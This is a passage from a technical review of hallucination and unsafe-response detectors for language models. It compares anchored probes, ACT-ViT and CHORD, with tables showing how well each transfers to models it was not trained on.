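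Moschella and colleagues acknowledge that cosines change under a shift, but point out that neural networks often include steps that centre their states. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, are less confident, because transformer states often have shifted means and unequal spreads. They replace the cosine with

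*s*(**x**, **a**) = (**x** − **μ**)<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>(**a** − **μ**)

where **μ** is the mean of the model's states and Σ is their covariance matrix. Subtracting **μ** removes the shift, and multiplying by Σ<sup>−1</sup> removes the stretching. The developer estimates both from unlabelled examples.

In one test, Svendsen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using an English model's representations, then ran it on a French model's. With random anchors and cosine similarity, its F1 score was 0.69. With the new similarity and anchors learned from data, it was 0.92, close to the 0.94 of a classifier trained directly on the French model. They changed the similarity and the anchors together, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

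The original method, relative representations, also performed considerably worse after transfer. Moschella and colleagues trained classifiers on one text model and ran them on another. On TREC, where the task is to identify the type of answer a question calls for, the average F1 with relative representations was 0.88 when the model stayed the same and 0.76 when it changed. Raw coordinates gave 0.21 after the change. On five-level review ratings, F1 with relative representations fell from 0.49 to 0.33. These classifiers all predict something about the text a model reads, whereas a hallucination detector has to predict something about the model's own answer.

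### The procedure for a portable probe

Bakker and Louizos use these steps:

1. Choose 300 to 600 anchor prompts at random from the source's training data and fix their order. The anchors need no labels.
2. Run the source model on each anchor. Take the hidden state at the last prompt token from every layer and join these states end to end into one long vector.
3. Build a joined vector for each labelled source example in the same way, and compute its angle to every anchor.
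4. Standardise the angles and train a logistic regression on them.
5. Run the target model on the same anchors, without labels, and store its joined vectors.
6. For each new example, compute the angles to the target's own anchor vectors. Apply the source's standardisation and probe unchanged.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the joined vector has 32 layers × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. Measuring its angle to each of 300 anchors reduces it to 300 numbers. The target model's depth and width affect only the length of its joined vectors, so the developer doesn't have to match layers. Bakker and Louizos call this version a global anchored probe. Their local anchored probe computes the angles within a single layer, so the developer has to match layers between the models by relative depth.

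Some tasks require reading generated text rather than the end of the prompt. For safety monitoring, the method computes the angles for each generated token and then averages them. For mathematics, it averages the hidden states over the tokens so far and then computes the angles.

The standardisation in step 6 matters more for nonlinear probes. Bakker and Louizos tested a small neural network on two safety datasets. When they standardised with the source's means and standard deviations, its AUROC after transfer was only 0.577 and 0.629. Standardising with the angles of the target's own anchors raised these to 0.765 and 0.780, again without labels. The same change shifted the AUROC of linear probes by about 0.01 at most.

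### Large layers dominate the joined vector

Joining all layers removes the choice of a layer from the procedure, but it doesn't give every layer an equal say. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer. If layer *l* has states of length *n*<sub>*l*</sub> for both examples, and the angle between them there is θ<sub>*l*</sub>, the overall angle θ satisfies

cos θ = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *n*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>2</sup> cos θ<sub>*l*</sub> / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *n*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>2</sup>

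Each layer's weight is therefore proportional to its squared length. If the states in three layers have lengths 1, 2 and 10, the weights are about 1%, 4% and 95%. If two examples point in the same direction in the first two layers and are 60° apart in the third, their overall angle is 58°, so the first two layers reduce it by only 2°.

Hidden states usually grow longer with depth because each layer adds its output to the state it received, so a global probe may depend mostly on the later layers. If the states of two models grow at different rates, the relative weights of their layers would also differ. Scaling each layer's state to length 1 before joining would equalise the weights, but Bakker and Louizos join the raw states.

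Their comparisons with single layers show no clear loss from this. On mathematics, a local probe scored 0.785 after transfer when they chose its layer and source using only source-model labels, against 0.780 for the global probe. On Toxic-chat, the global probe scored 0.836 and the local probe 0.820, and on BeaverTails the two tied.

### Results on held-out models

The trivia and safety tests use six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems to train a probe, so Bakker and Louizos used a separate pool for the mathematics tests, with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model in a pool is the target in turn, and they choose its probe using only the source models, as described earlier.

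The trivia probes use the model's state just before it answers to predict which of two options is correct. The MMLU questions all come from the subject "miscellaneous", which has 783 questions. The mathematics task is the one described earlier. The safety probes predict whether Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies harmful content, would label a response unsafe.

| Test | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
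|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, correct option | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU, correct option | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ, correct option | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| MATH-500, solution correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| BeaverTails, response unsafe | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat, response unsafe | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

Replacing thousands of coordinates with a few hundred angles lowers the probes' performance only slightly on the original model, and even improves it on mathematics. After transfer, performance drops very little on MMLU and SciQ, and much more on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. The transferred probes do far better than ordinary probes on raw hidden states, which scored at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

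Transfer between some pairs of models was much worse than average. On BeaverTails, an anchored probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.829, but one moved from Mistral to Llama scored 0.429. Mistral's probe was the worst source on the safety tasks, averaging 0.664 on other models, although Mistral was a good target. Transfer was only modestly better within model families, averaging 0.849, than across them, averaging 0.808.

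### What the correct-option probes may be reading

A probe can predict the correct option without detecting the model's errors. A model's choice is largely fixed just before it answers, and Bakker and Louizos found that transferred probes could read that choice with an AUROC between 0.983 and 0.999. The six models chose correctly on 95.8% of the SciQ questions, so a probe that only read their choices would appear to predict the correct option very well.

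The models' accuracy gives a rough estimate of how well such a probe would do. Suppose the probe measures how strongly the model prefers option A to option B, and that this preference is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean μ when A is correct or −μ when B is correct. The model then answers correctly with probability Φ(μ), and its preference predicts the correct option with an AUROC of Φ(√2 μ).

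| Questions | Models' average accuracy | Estimated AUROC of the preference alone | Anchored probe, new model | Anchored probe, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 68.8% | 0.76 | 0.731 | 0.891 |
| MMLU | 87.4% | 0.95 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 95.8% | 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.994 |

The transferred scores are close to the estimates on all three datasets. Only the same-model probe on TruthfulQA scores far above its estimate, and TruthfulQA is also where scores drop most after transfer. The estimate assumes a distribution chosen for convenience and uses accuracies averaged over six models, so the agreement doesn't prove that the probes detect preferences. But these results are what we would expect if the target's preference transferred and the additional signal did not.

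A test on three sizes of Llama supports the same conclusion. Bakker and Louizos trained correct-option probes on a broader set of MMLU questions and moved them between the 1B, 8B and 70B models, averaging the results over several training set sizes.

| Trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

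The probe trained on the 1B model scores much better on the 70B model than on the 1B model itself. Bakker and Louizos conclude that a developer could save compute by training a probe on the small model and using it on the large one. The high score may partly reflect that the 70B model's preferred option is usually right, but preference alone doesn't explain every result, since the 70B model's probe does worse on the 8B model than the 1B model's probe does.

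A probe that tracks the model's preference rather than the truth can't detect confident errors, because it gives a high score to the wrong option the model chose. A weak preference could still be a useful warning, but the probabilities of the option letters measure that directly, and Bakker and Louizos compare their probes with other probes rather than with token probabilities. A sharper test would use only the questions the target model gets wrong and check whether the probe gives the correct option a higher score. A probe that tracks preference would score well below 0.5 on this test.

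The mathematics task comes closest to detecting a model's own errors, but it is still quite different from hallucination detection. The probe takes only the opening of the solution as input, so it may be measuring the difficulty of the problem. A failed derivation is also a different kind of error from an invented fact. The safety probes also use the model's own text, but their labels concern harm. None of these tests covers factual errors in freely written answers.

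### Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA

All five probes moved to Llama-3.2-3B scored near or below chance on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, with an average of 0.464, so choosing among the sources couldn't help. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well, so the model's hidden states did contain the information a probe needs.

Bakker and Louizos connect the failure to the model's accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of these questions correctly, the lowest of the six. Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, the target model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the average score of the probes moved to it. They suggest that transfer may be less reliable on models that do a task badly.

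We would also expect this correlation if transferred probes read the target's preference, because an inaccurate model's preference is weak evidence of the truth. At 55.8% accuracy, the estimated AUROC would be 0.58. The observed average is lower, so the probes probably failed to read even the preference usefully. The experiments can't separate low accuracy from other peculiarities of this small model, but they rule out a general incompatibility, because the probes moved to Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.845 on the safety tasks.

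The poor result on Llama-3.2-3B explains only part of the TruthfulQA loss. Before any source selection, the average over the six targets was 0.725. Leaving out Llama-3.2-3B raises it to about 0.78, still far below the same-model average of 0.891.

A developer can't use this pattern as an early warning, because measuring the target's accuracy requires labelled answers. Bakker and Louizos also looked for a warning that needs no labels by measuring how similarly two models arrange the anchors. On the safety tasks, this similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.146 with transfer AUROC.

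### GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics

The failure on GPT-OSS-20B described earlier did not depend on the amount of training data. With 2,000 training examples, transferred probes scored 0.524 and anchored probes trained on the model itself scored 0.787. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.531 and 0.785.

Bakker and Louizos point out that GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks. The models in the source pool don't use this routing. But GPT-OSS-20B also differs from them in other aspects of its design and training, so one failing model isn't enough to establish the cause.

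The kind of text the probe reads may matter as well. GPT-OSS-20B ran at medium reasoning effort, so its first 128 tokens may be preliminary reasoning, while the source models may already be writing their solutions. The other results on this model fit that explanation. On trivia, where the probe reads the end of the prompt, transferred probes averaged 0.944 for the correct option. On Toxic-chat, where the probe reads generated text, they scored 0.669. Even a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached only 0.731 there, so the Toxic-chat result is weaker evidence of a transfer problem. Reading GPT-OSS-20B from the start of its final solution would test this explanation, as would adding another reasoning model to the source pool.

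Probes also transferred poorly to Gemma-3-12B on Toxic-chat. They averaged 0.726, against 0.869 for probes trained on that model, and the standard error over three runs was 0.114. Gemma-3-12B has no expert routing, so routing can't be the only reason that transfer to an unfamiliar family fails.

### Recall at 10% false positives

The larger loss in recall seen earlier on BeaverTails also appears in other tests. Bakker and Louizos report these recall figures at a false positive rate of 10%.

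| Test | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.7% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| Trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K | 18.3% | 36.6% | 30.8% |
| BeaverTails | 86.0% | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat | 68.6% | 65.9% | 53.0% |

On Toxic-chat, the transferred probe finds about half of the unsafe responses, where the same-model probe finds two thirds.

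The mathematics figures should be read differently, because the positive class there is a correct solution. A recall of 38.7% means the probe recognises 38.7% of correct solutions while wrongly passing 10% of incorrect ones. A developer looking for errors wants to know the share of incorrect solutions caught when 10% of correct ones are wrongly flagged. The recall figures don't give that share because recall at a fixed false positive rate, unlike AUROC, depends on which class counts as positive.

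The trivia figures have a similar limitation, since their positive class is "the second option is correct". Recall after transfer was 98.4% on SciQ and 87.9% on MMLU but only 34.0% on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, selecting the source by its performance on other source models gave slightly lower recall than the 37.4% average over all sources.

### New data and updated models

Anchored probes also do better than ordinary ones when the questions change. Ordinary probes trained on TruthfulQA and tested on SciQ scored 0.749 on the same model, while anchored probes scored 0.880. When the model changed too, anchored probes scored 0.826. Over all such pairs of trivia datasets, anchored probes averaged 0.870 on the same model and 0.861 on a new one.

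In mathematics, an anchored probe moved from MATH to GSM8K and to a new model scored 0.705, while an ordinary probe that changed only its dataset scored 0.630. A developer without labels for the new questions would have done better with an anchored probe from another model than with an ordinary probe from the developer's own model.

Probes transferred less well on the safety datasets. A probe moved to both a new model and a new dataset scored 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, but only 0.651 in the other direction. Much of that lower score comes from the change of dataset, since anchored probes that stayed on the same model scored 0.702 in that direction.

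For fine-tuned versions of one model, Bakker and Louizos joined six layers instead of all. After the refusal training described earlier, the anchored probes lost 0.03 to 0.04 on Qwen2.5-3B, less than half as much as ordinary probes, and at most 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B. Anchored probes on single layers were less dependable, and on the 7B model they usually lost more than ordinary probes.

These tests compared the updated model's states with anchor states stored from the original model. Recomputing the anchor states with the updated model did not reliably improve the six-layer probe and sometimes made it worse. Reusing stored anchor states works only while the old and new models share coordinates, so moving to a separately trained model still requires running the anchors through that model.

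### Choosing the anchors

Anchors have to differ from one another to be useful. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a single anchor, or one example repeated many times, produces a collapsed representation. If anchor 1 were used twice in the two-dimensional example, the answer's angles would be 30° and 30°, and a different answer at (1.73, −1) would get the same pair.

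Random sampling avoids exact repetition but doesn't guarantee that the anchors cover the data well. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) describes two alternatives. Farthest-point sampling selects examples that are far apart, and the k-means method divides the examples into clusters and takes the examples nearest the cluster centres. Because which examples are far apart may differ between models, the paper selects candidates with each model, pools them and draws the final anchors at random from the pool. Svendsen and colleagues build each anchor as a weighted average of many shared examples, with the same weights in every model. Averaging reduces the influence of any one example that a model places oddly.

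Adding anchors doesn't reliably improve a probe's transfer. When Bakker and Louizos raised the number from 100 to 400, the transferred score on two-option TruthfulQA fell from 0.759 to 0.727, while the score on four-option MMLU rose from 0.936 to 0.946. On the broader MMLU set, the average score was 0.768 with 300 anchors and 0.747 with 1,000. Each extra anchor adds a weight to the probe, which can then fit details of the source model that don't carry over to the target model.

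Coverage may explain part of the difference between the two safety datasets. Toxic-chat examples were on average 69.3° from the nearest BeaverTails anchor, while BeaverTails examples were 67.7° from the nearest Toxic-chat anchor. The gap is small, and across all tests this distance was only moderately related to the loss. Bakker and Louizos also drew half the anchors from each dataset, using a variant that averages each anchor over the model's own completion. In the weak direction, recall at 10% false positives rose from 24.9% to 35.5%, but the average AUROC over both directions fell from 0.750 to 0.704.

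Probes can tolerate some errors in how anchors are paired between models. In another experiment, Bakker and Louizos removed the pairing of the 600 anchors and tried to recover it using only the angles between anchors within each model. They recovered 20.7% of the pairs, against 0.16% by chance. Probes that used this matching averaged 0.790, compared with 0.832 for the true pairing and 0.548 for random ones. Between model families on Toxic-chat, however, the matching found only 5.3% of the pairs, and the average fell from 0.846 to 0.688. A developer who controls both models doesn't need matching, because they can keep the anchors in the same order.

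## Training one detector on several models

An anchored probe learns from the labelled answers of one source model, so it can pick up patterns that hold only for that model. Training one detector on several models should make this less likely, because such a pattern improves its predictions on only a fraction of the training data. Two designs take this approach. ACT-ViT, by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, gives each model its own linear map and needs labelled answers to fit the map for a new model, while CHORD, by Deng and colleagues, requires no fitting on the new model.

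### How ACT-ViT works

ACT-ViT treats the hidden states of an answer like an image. The layers and tokens form the grid of pixels, and each hidden state takes the place of a pixel's colour values. The detector has three parts:

1. **Pooling.** The layers form eight groups. For each token and coordinate, the detector keeps the largest value in each group. It keeps up to 100 answer tokens, so every answer becomes a grid of 8 by 100 vectors.
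2. **Adapter.** A matrix *W* maps each of these 800 vectors from the model's own width to a width that all models share. Each language model has its own *W*.
3. **Backbone.** A vision transformer, a network designed for images, cuts the grid into patches and turns them into one score. All models share the backbone.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues train the adapters and the backbone together on labelled answers from all the source models. To add a model, they freeze the backbone and train a new adapter from scratch on that model's labelled answers, so the transfer is not zero-shot. The adapter is much larger than a linear probe. If the shared width is 128, the embedding size they use in joint training, an adapter for a 4,096-wide model has 524,288 weights, compared with 4,097 for the probe.

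### What a linear adapter can repair

The adapter computes *W*<sup>T</sup>**h** from a hidden state **h**. Suppose a second model's states are rotated, so that it has *Q***h** where the first has **h**. An adapter equal to *QW* then gives

(*QW*)<sup>T</sup>*Q***h** = *W*<sup>T</sup>*Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q***h** = *W*<sup>T</sup>**h**

The backbone receives exactly the same input as before. A suitable matrix can also undo unequal stretching of the coordinates, and its dimensions can be chosen to fit models of different widths.

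However, ACT-ViT pools before it applies the adapter. It pools each group of layers by taking the largest value in each coordinate, so the result depends on the model's arbitrary coordinates. The table shows two pairs of states, each from two layers in the same group.

| States in the original model | Pooled | States after a 90° rotation | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
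| (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The two pairs are distinct in the original model, but both become (0, 1) in the rotated model, so no adapter can separate them afterwards. Averaging the layers would avoid this, because averaging rotated states gives the same result as rotating their average. Reordering the coordinates causes no problem under either kind of pooling.

The adapter can't correct a mismatch in depth either, because it applies the same matrix everywhere in the grid. As written, the pooling algorithm pads Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers to 32 and then groups them in fours. Qwen's last layers end up in the seventh row and the eighth contains only padding, whereas the last layers of a 32-layer Llama fill the eighth row. The backbone must handle this difference without retraining.

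### ACT-ViT on a held-out model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues used three models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and five datasets (TriviaQA, Movies, IMDB, and HotpotQA with and without supporting documents). HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. Each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset had 10,000 labelled answers for training, including 2,000 for validation. They trained the detector on two of the models, froze its backbone, and then fitted a separate adapter for each dataset on the third model. Because the three models come from different families, the backbone was not trained on any model from the third model's family.

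The adapted detector beat both the best linear probe and the best probability score in 13 of the 15 cases. On Movies with Qwen, it scored 0.950 against the probe's 0.932. Its largest gain was on HotpotQA without documents, also with Qwen, where it scored 0.873 against 0.806. It lost by 0.013 on Movies with Llama and by a negligible amount on IMDB with Mistral. A few of the wins are too small to matter. For example, the margin on HotpotQA with documents was 0.001 for Llama, which is smaller than the standard deviations of up to 0.006 across random seeds in the jointly trained detector's scores.

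The probability scores in this comparison appear to contain a mistake. The held-out-model table gives Qwen's best probability score as exactly 0.500 on all five datasets, but in the main results its best scores on the same datasets range from 0.674 to 0.748. Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't explain the difference where they present the results, and five identical scores at chance look more like placeholders than measurements. The count of 13 doesn't change, because the probes for Qwen also beat the higher scores.

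It is more important to know whether the frozen backbone helped at all, because someone with 10,000 labelled answers from the new model could instead train all of ACT-ViT on them from scratch. The main results include that detector, so we can compare averages over the five datasets.

| Detector | Mistral | Llama | Qwen | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
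| ACT-ViT trained from scratch on each dataset | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| ACT-ViT with a frozen backbone and a new adapter | 0.825 | 0.822 | 0.894 | 0.847 |
| ACT-ViT trained on all models and datasets together | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.896 | 0.855 |

Every detector in the table uses the target's labels. The transferred backbone improves on training from scratch by only 0.003 and does worse in six of the 15 cases. Most of its advantage over the probe therefore comes from reading many layers and tokens, which ACT-ViT also does without transfer. Training on all the models and datasets together adds another 0.008, but this detector also learns from the target's answers on the other four datasets, so we can't attribute the gain to the other models.

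The result shows that a frozen backbone can work with a model it has never processed. But a large trainable adapter might extract much of the signal even through a poor backbone. The held-out comparison doesn't include a control that freezes a randomly initialised backbone and trains only the adapter, which would show how much the backbone had learned from the source models.

Transfer should help most when labels are scarce. ACT-ViT has a better result in this setting, but it tested a new combination of model and dataset rather than a new model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained on 14 of the 15 combinations, leaving out Mistral on HotpotQA, and then adjusted Mistral's adapter using some of the labels from that combination. With about 1,000 examples, the detector outperformed a probe trained on all 10,000. Mistral's adapter had already learned from the other four datasets. A new model's adapter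 would start without this training, so it could need many more labels.

ACT-ViT's zero-shot tests also change the dataset but keep the model. Without any labels from the held-out dataset, ACT-ViT beat the best probability score in 13 of 15 cases, including by 0.37 on IMDB with Mistral. It cannot be applied zero-shot to a new model, because an untrained adapter would give the backbone meaningless input.

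### The relational pilot behind CHORD

CHORD is an attempt to detect hallucinations without labels from the target model. Deng and colleagues start from the idea that the relations between hidden states within one answer may be similar across models even if the states themselves are not. They first tested this with fixed formulas, using seven tokens near the end of the answer and five middle layers.

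The most detailed version pads every hidden state to a width of 8,192 with the scattered zeros described earlier, then cuts it into 64 blocks of 128 numbers. Each combination of layer, token and block is a node in a graph, which gives 7 × 5 × 64 = 2,240 nodes. The relation between nodes *u* and *v*, with blocks **x**<sub>*u*</sub> and **x**<sub>*v*</sub>, is

*R*(*u*, *v*) = exp(−|Δlayer|/2) × exp(−|Δtoken|/2) × ‖**x**<sub>*u*</sub> − **x**<sub>*v*</sub>‖

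where Δlayer and Δtoken count steps among the selected layers and tokens. Each node then receives an average of the other nodes' blocks, weighted by *R*. Averaging the results over all nodes gives 128 numbers for the whole answer. Simpler versions use only tokens, only layers or only blocks as nodes.

Deng and colleagues trained a small neural network on these features from one model and ran it on another. They tested five pairs of models, and in two of those pairs both models came from the same family. The overlap column gives the share of an example's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common.

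| Features | Neighbour overlap | AUROC on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of hidden states | 0.03–0.11 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.10–0.24 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.17–0.30 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks | 0.07–0.21 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Joint relations | 0.15–0.30 | 0.69–0.73 |

On the same data, perplexity scored about 0.63. Semantic entropy, which samples further answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored about 0.75. The joint relations thus did better than a training-free method that needs little compute and slightly worse than one that needs a lot. Neighbour overlap does not reliably predict transfer, since relations between blocks transferred about as well as relations between tokens despite lower overlap.

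Part of the 0.69–0.73 AUROC may come from the detector recognising the task. The pilot mixed examples from seven benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics and programming, and seems to have computed one AUROC over the mixture. If models make more errors on some benchmarks than on others, a feature that separates code from prose can score above chance, as happened with RAGTruth. CHORD's main results avoid this problem by giving a separate AUROC for each benchmark.

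The formula makes the improvement hard to explain. In the version with tokens as nodes, the output is a weighted average of hidden states, with weights that sum to 1, so it differs from the plain average only in how much each token counts. Rotating the model's coordinates leaves the distances and weights unchanged but rotates the output. A classifier trained on one model's coordinates should then fail on the other's, just as it does with the plain average. Deng and colleagues point out that the final averaging doesn't depend on the order of the nodes, but a rotation keeps that order and changes the coordinates within each node.

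The neural network could be using something that rotation doesn't change, such as the length of the output vector. But the plain average also has a length, and it performed at chance when transferred. The pilot therefore gives a reason to study relations but doesn't show why they work.

### What CHORD can learn from padded coordinates

CHORD replaces the fixed relations with learned ones and uses fewer hidden states. It reads the hidden states of three tokens near the end of the answer at three middle layers and splits each state into 64 blocks, which gives 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 nodes. A learned matrix turns each block into 256 numbers, and CHORD adds learned vectors that mark the node's layer, token and block.

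For every ordered pair of nodes, a small network combines their differences in position with the cosine and distance between their contents to produce a vector that describes their relation. In ordinary attention, a node collects information from other nodes according to how well their contents match. CHORD's relation-aware attention adds the relation vector both to the calculation of this match and to the information that passes between the nodes. After two rounds of attention, CHORD combines all the nodes into one vector and predicts the probability that the answer is truthful.

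Padding doesn't align the coordinates, so the thirtieth block of Llama's hidden state doesn't correspond to the thirtieth block of Qwen's, but CHORD applies the same matrix to both.

A detector trained on several models can use quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose each coordinate is a block, and the hidden states of two tokens differ by (3, 4) in one model. The block distances are then 3 and 4. In a rotated copy of the model, the same difference might be (5, 0), with block distances of 5 and 0. The distances change, but their squares still add up to 25. A network that sums over the blocks can therefore learn how far the hidden state moves from one token or layer to the next. Padding with zeros doesn't affect these distances.

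CHORD reads nine hidden states per answer. Any property of these nine vectors that a rotation leaves unchanged can be computed from 45 numbers, their nine lengths and 36 pairwise inner products. A simple classifier trained on these numbers would be a useful baseline. If it transferred as well as CHORD, a developer could drop the graph, the blocks and the padding. If CHORD did much better, it would have to be using similarities between the models' actual coordinates, which the earlier results with ordinary probes give little reason to expect.

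CHORD can also learn patterns that don't transfer. The positions of the zeros reveal a model's width, because a 4,096-wide model fills every second position and an 8,192-wide model fills them all. A flexible network could use this to recognise each source model and learn a separate rule for it, which would fit the training data well but be useless on a new model.

### Training against a held-out source model

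To discourage such rules, Deng and colleagues imitate the arrival of a new model throughout training. They use a method called Feature-Critic, which trains a second network, the critic, alongside the detector. The critic looks at the detector's internal summary of a batch of answers and outputs a penalty. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick one source model at random and set it aside.
2. Make a trial update of the detector on the other source models, using only its prediction errors. Measure its loss on the model set aside.
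3. Go back and make a different trial update, using the prediction errors plus the critic's penalty. Measure the loss again.
4. Adjust the critic so that the update with the penalty does better on the model set aside.
5. Update the detector itself on the other source models, with the penalty included.

Suppose the loss on the held-out model is 0.62 after the ordinary update and 0.60 after the update with the penalty. Because the penalty lowered the loss, training pushes the critic further in that direction. If the second loss were 0.65, training would push the critic the other way. In the last tenth of training, the critic stays fixed while the detector learns from all the source models. The finished detector doesn't use the critic.

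The method simulates transfer to a new model by holding out one source model at each step. This is easier than the final test, which holds out a whole family, because the detector may still learn from a related model, such as Qwen3-14B when Qwen3-8B is held out. Holding out a whole source family at each step would match the final test more closely, but with two source families, the detector would then learn from only one at a time.

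### CHORD on held-out families

The main test uses the eight target models and seven benchmarks described earlier. For each target, Deng and colleagues trained CHORD on the five or six models from the other two families. They split the questions before the models answered them, so no test question appeared in training. The best training-free method overall was InterrogateLLM, which prompts the model to reconstruct the question from its answer and compares the result with the original. The table shows averages over the benchmarks.

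| Target model | InterrogateLLM | CHORD without held-out training | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.709 | 0.717 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.709 | 0.718 | 0.788 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.796 |
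| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 | 0.804 |

CHORD came first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its advantage was largest on tool use (0.856 against 0.742) and smallest on programming (0.734 against 0.694). These are the strongest published zero-shot results across model families in this report. CHORD also needs only one answer from the target model, whereas InterrogateLLM requires generating more text.

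Most of CHORD's advantage over InterrogateLLM depends on held-out training. Without it, CHORD's average lead shrinks from 0.089 to 0.012. On Llama-3.2-3B, CHORD then scores 0.714 and InterrogateLLM 0.707, a difference that would hardly justify collecting labels from five other models. The smaller lead is consistent with the idea that a flexible detector learns rules specific to its source models unless held-out training prevents it.

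Relation-aware attention matters at least as much. When Deng and colleagues removed it and kept held-out training, the average fell to 0.708, slightly below InterrogateLLM. When they removed only the relations between tokens, between layers or between blocks, CHORD scored 0.759, 0.763 and 0.761 respectively, so no single kind of relation accounts for the result.

Even the weakened versions of CHORD do surprisingly well. Without the attention meant to find the relations, CHORD reaches 0.708, while MM, SEP and SAPLMA, which also received padded hidden states, stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. This version still has position vectors, several layers and tokens, and held-out training. Any of these might help, but none of them aligns one model's coordinates with another's.

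Deng and colleagues also chose the number of tokens, layers and blocks partly from tests on the same held-out model families as the main results. This breaks the rule of freezing the detector before looking at the target model's labels. The effect is probably small, because the scores changed little around the chosen values. For example, performance was almost the same with 128 blocks instead of 64.

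The main comparison has no score for CHORD trained on the target model, so it doesn't show what share of its performance CHORD retains on a new one. CHORD averaged 0.804 on new model families with familiar benchmarks, but 0.780 in the earlier test, which kept the model fixed and held out a benchmark. An unfamiliar task may therefore be harder for CHORD than an unfamiliar model, although the two tests also used different training data. Deng and colleagues caution that neither test covers a new model and a new benchmark at once, which is what many developers will face.

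### Labels, source models and computing costs

Both designs require training a new detector on answers from several models, rather than moving one the developer already has. They differ mainly in who has to supply labels afterwards.

| | ACT-ViT | CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers from the new model | 10,000 per dataset in the tests | None |
| Source models in the held-out tests | 2 | 5 or 6 |
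| Part fitted to the new model | Linear adapter | None |
| Hidden states read | All layers, up to 100 tokens | 3 layers, 3 tokens |
| Detector input for a model of width 4,096 | 3,276,800 numbers | 36,864 numbers before padding |
| Reported hardware | One L-40 GPU | Four H100 GPUs |

Labeling the answers of CHORD's source models is expensive. Deng and colleagues took up to 10,000 questions from each benchmark, used 80% for training, and had GPT-4o judge every model's answers. A developer who expects to change models once would spend less by labeling answers from the new model. Paying for the source labels makes more sense for someone who has to monitor many models or replaces them often.

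Training the detectors takes comparatively little compute. ACT-ViT trains on all 15 combinations in under three hours, and scoring an answer takes about 10<sup>−5</sup> seconds once the hidden states are available. Deng and colleagues needed the four H100s mainly to run the language models, especially the 70B one, and say that a consumer GPU could train the detector. Still, CHORD's graph has 576<sup>2</sup> = 331,776 ordered pairs of nodes. With 256 numbers per pair, the software would store about 85 million numbers for each answer if it held them all in memory at once.

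ACT-ViT needs a lot of storage. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), which proposes a rival detector called LOTUS, reports that ACT-ViT stored 106 to 122 gigabytes for each model's 99,600 TriviaQA answers. This is a little over one megabyte per answer and about four times what LOTUS stored.

We can't tell which design detects hallucinations better. Deng and colleagues didn't include ACT-ViT among their baselines, and the two papers share only one dataset, TriviaQA. On that dataset, the adapted ACT-ViT scored 0.826 on Llama-3-8B and CHORD scored 0.816 on Llama-3.1-8B. The models, prompts and rules for labelling answers all differ, so these similar scores are little evidence that the two designs perform equally well.

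### Independent tests

Other groups have confirmed that ACT-ViT is a good detector on the model it was trained on. In *ActMap*, Dardini and Calegari (2026) trained ACT-ViT on three models and four datasets, trying all 24 configurations its developers had published. It averaged 0.823, against 0.741 for the best training-free method. Their own detector, also called ActMap, scored 0.825 with an input 67 times smaller. In the LOTUS comparison, ACT-ViT led by 1.1 and 3.1 points on TriviaQA, but LOTUS did better on some of the other datasets.

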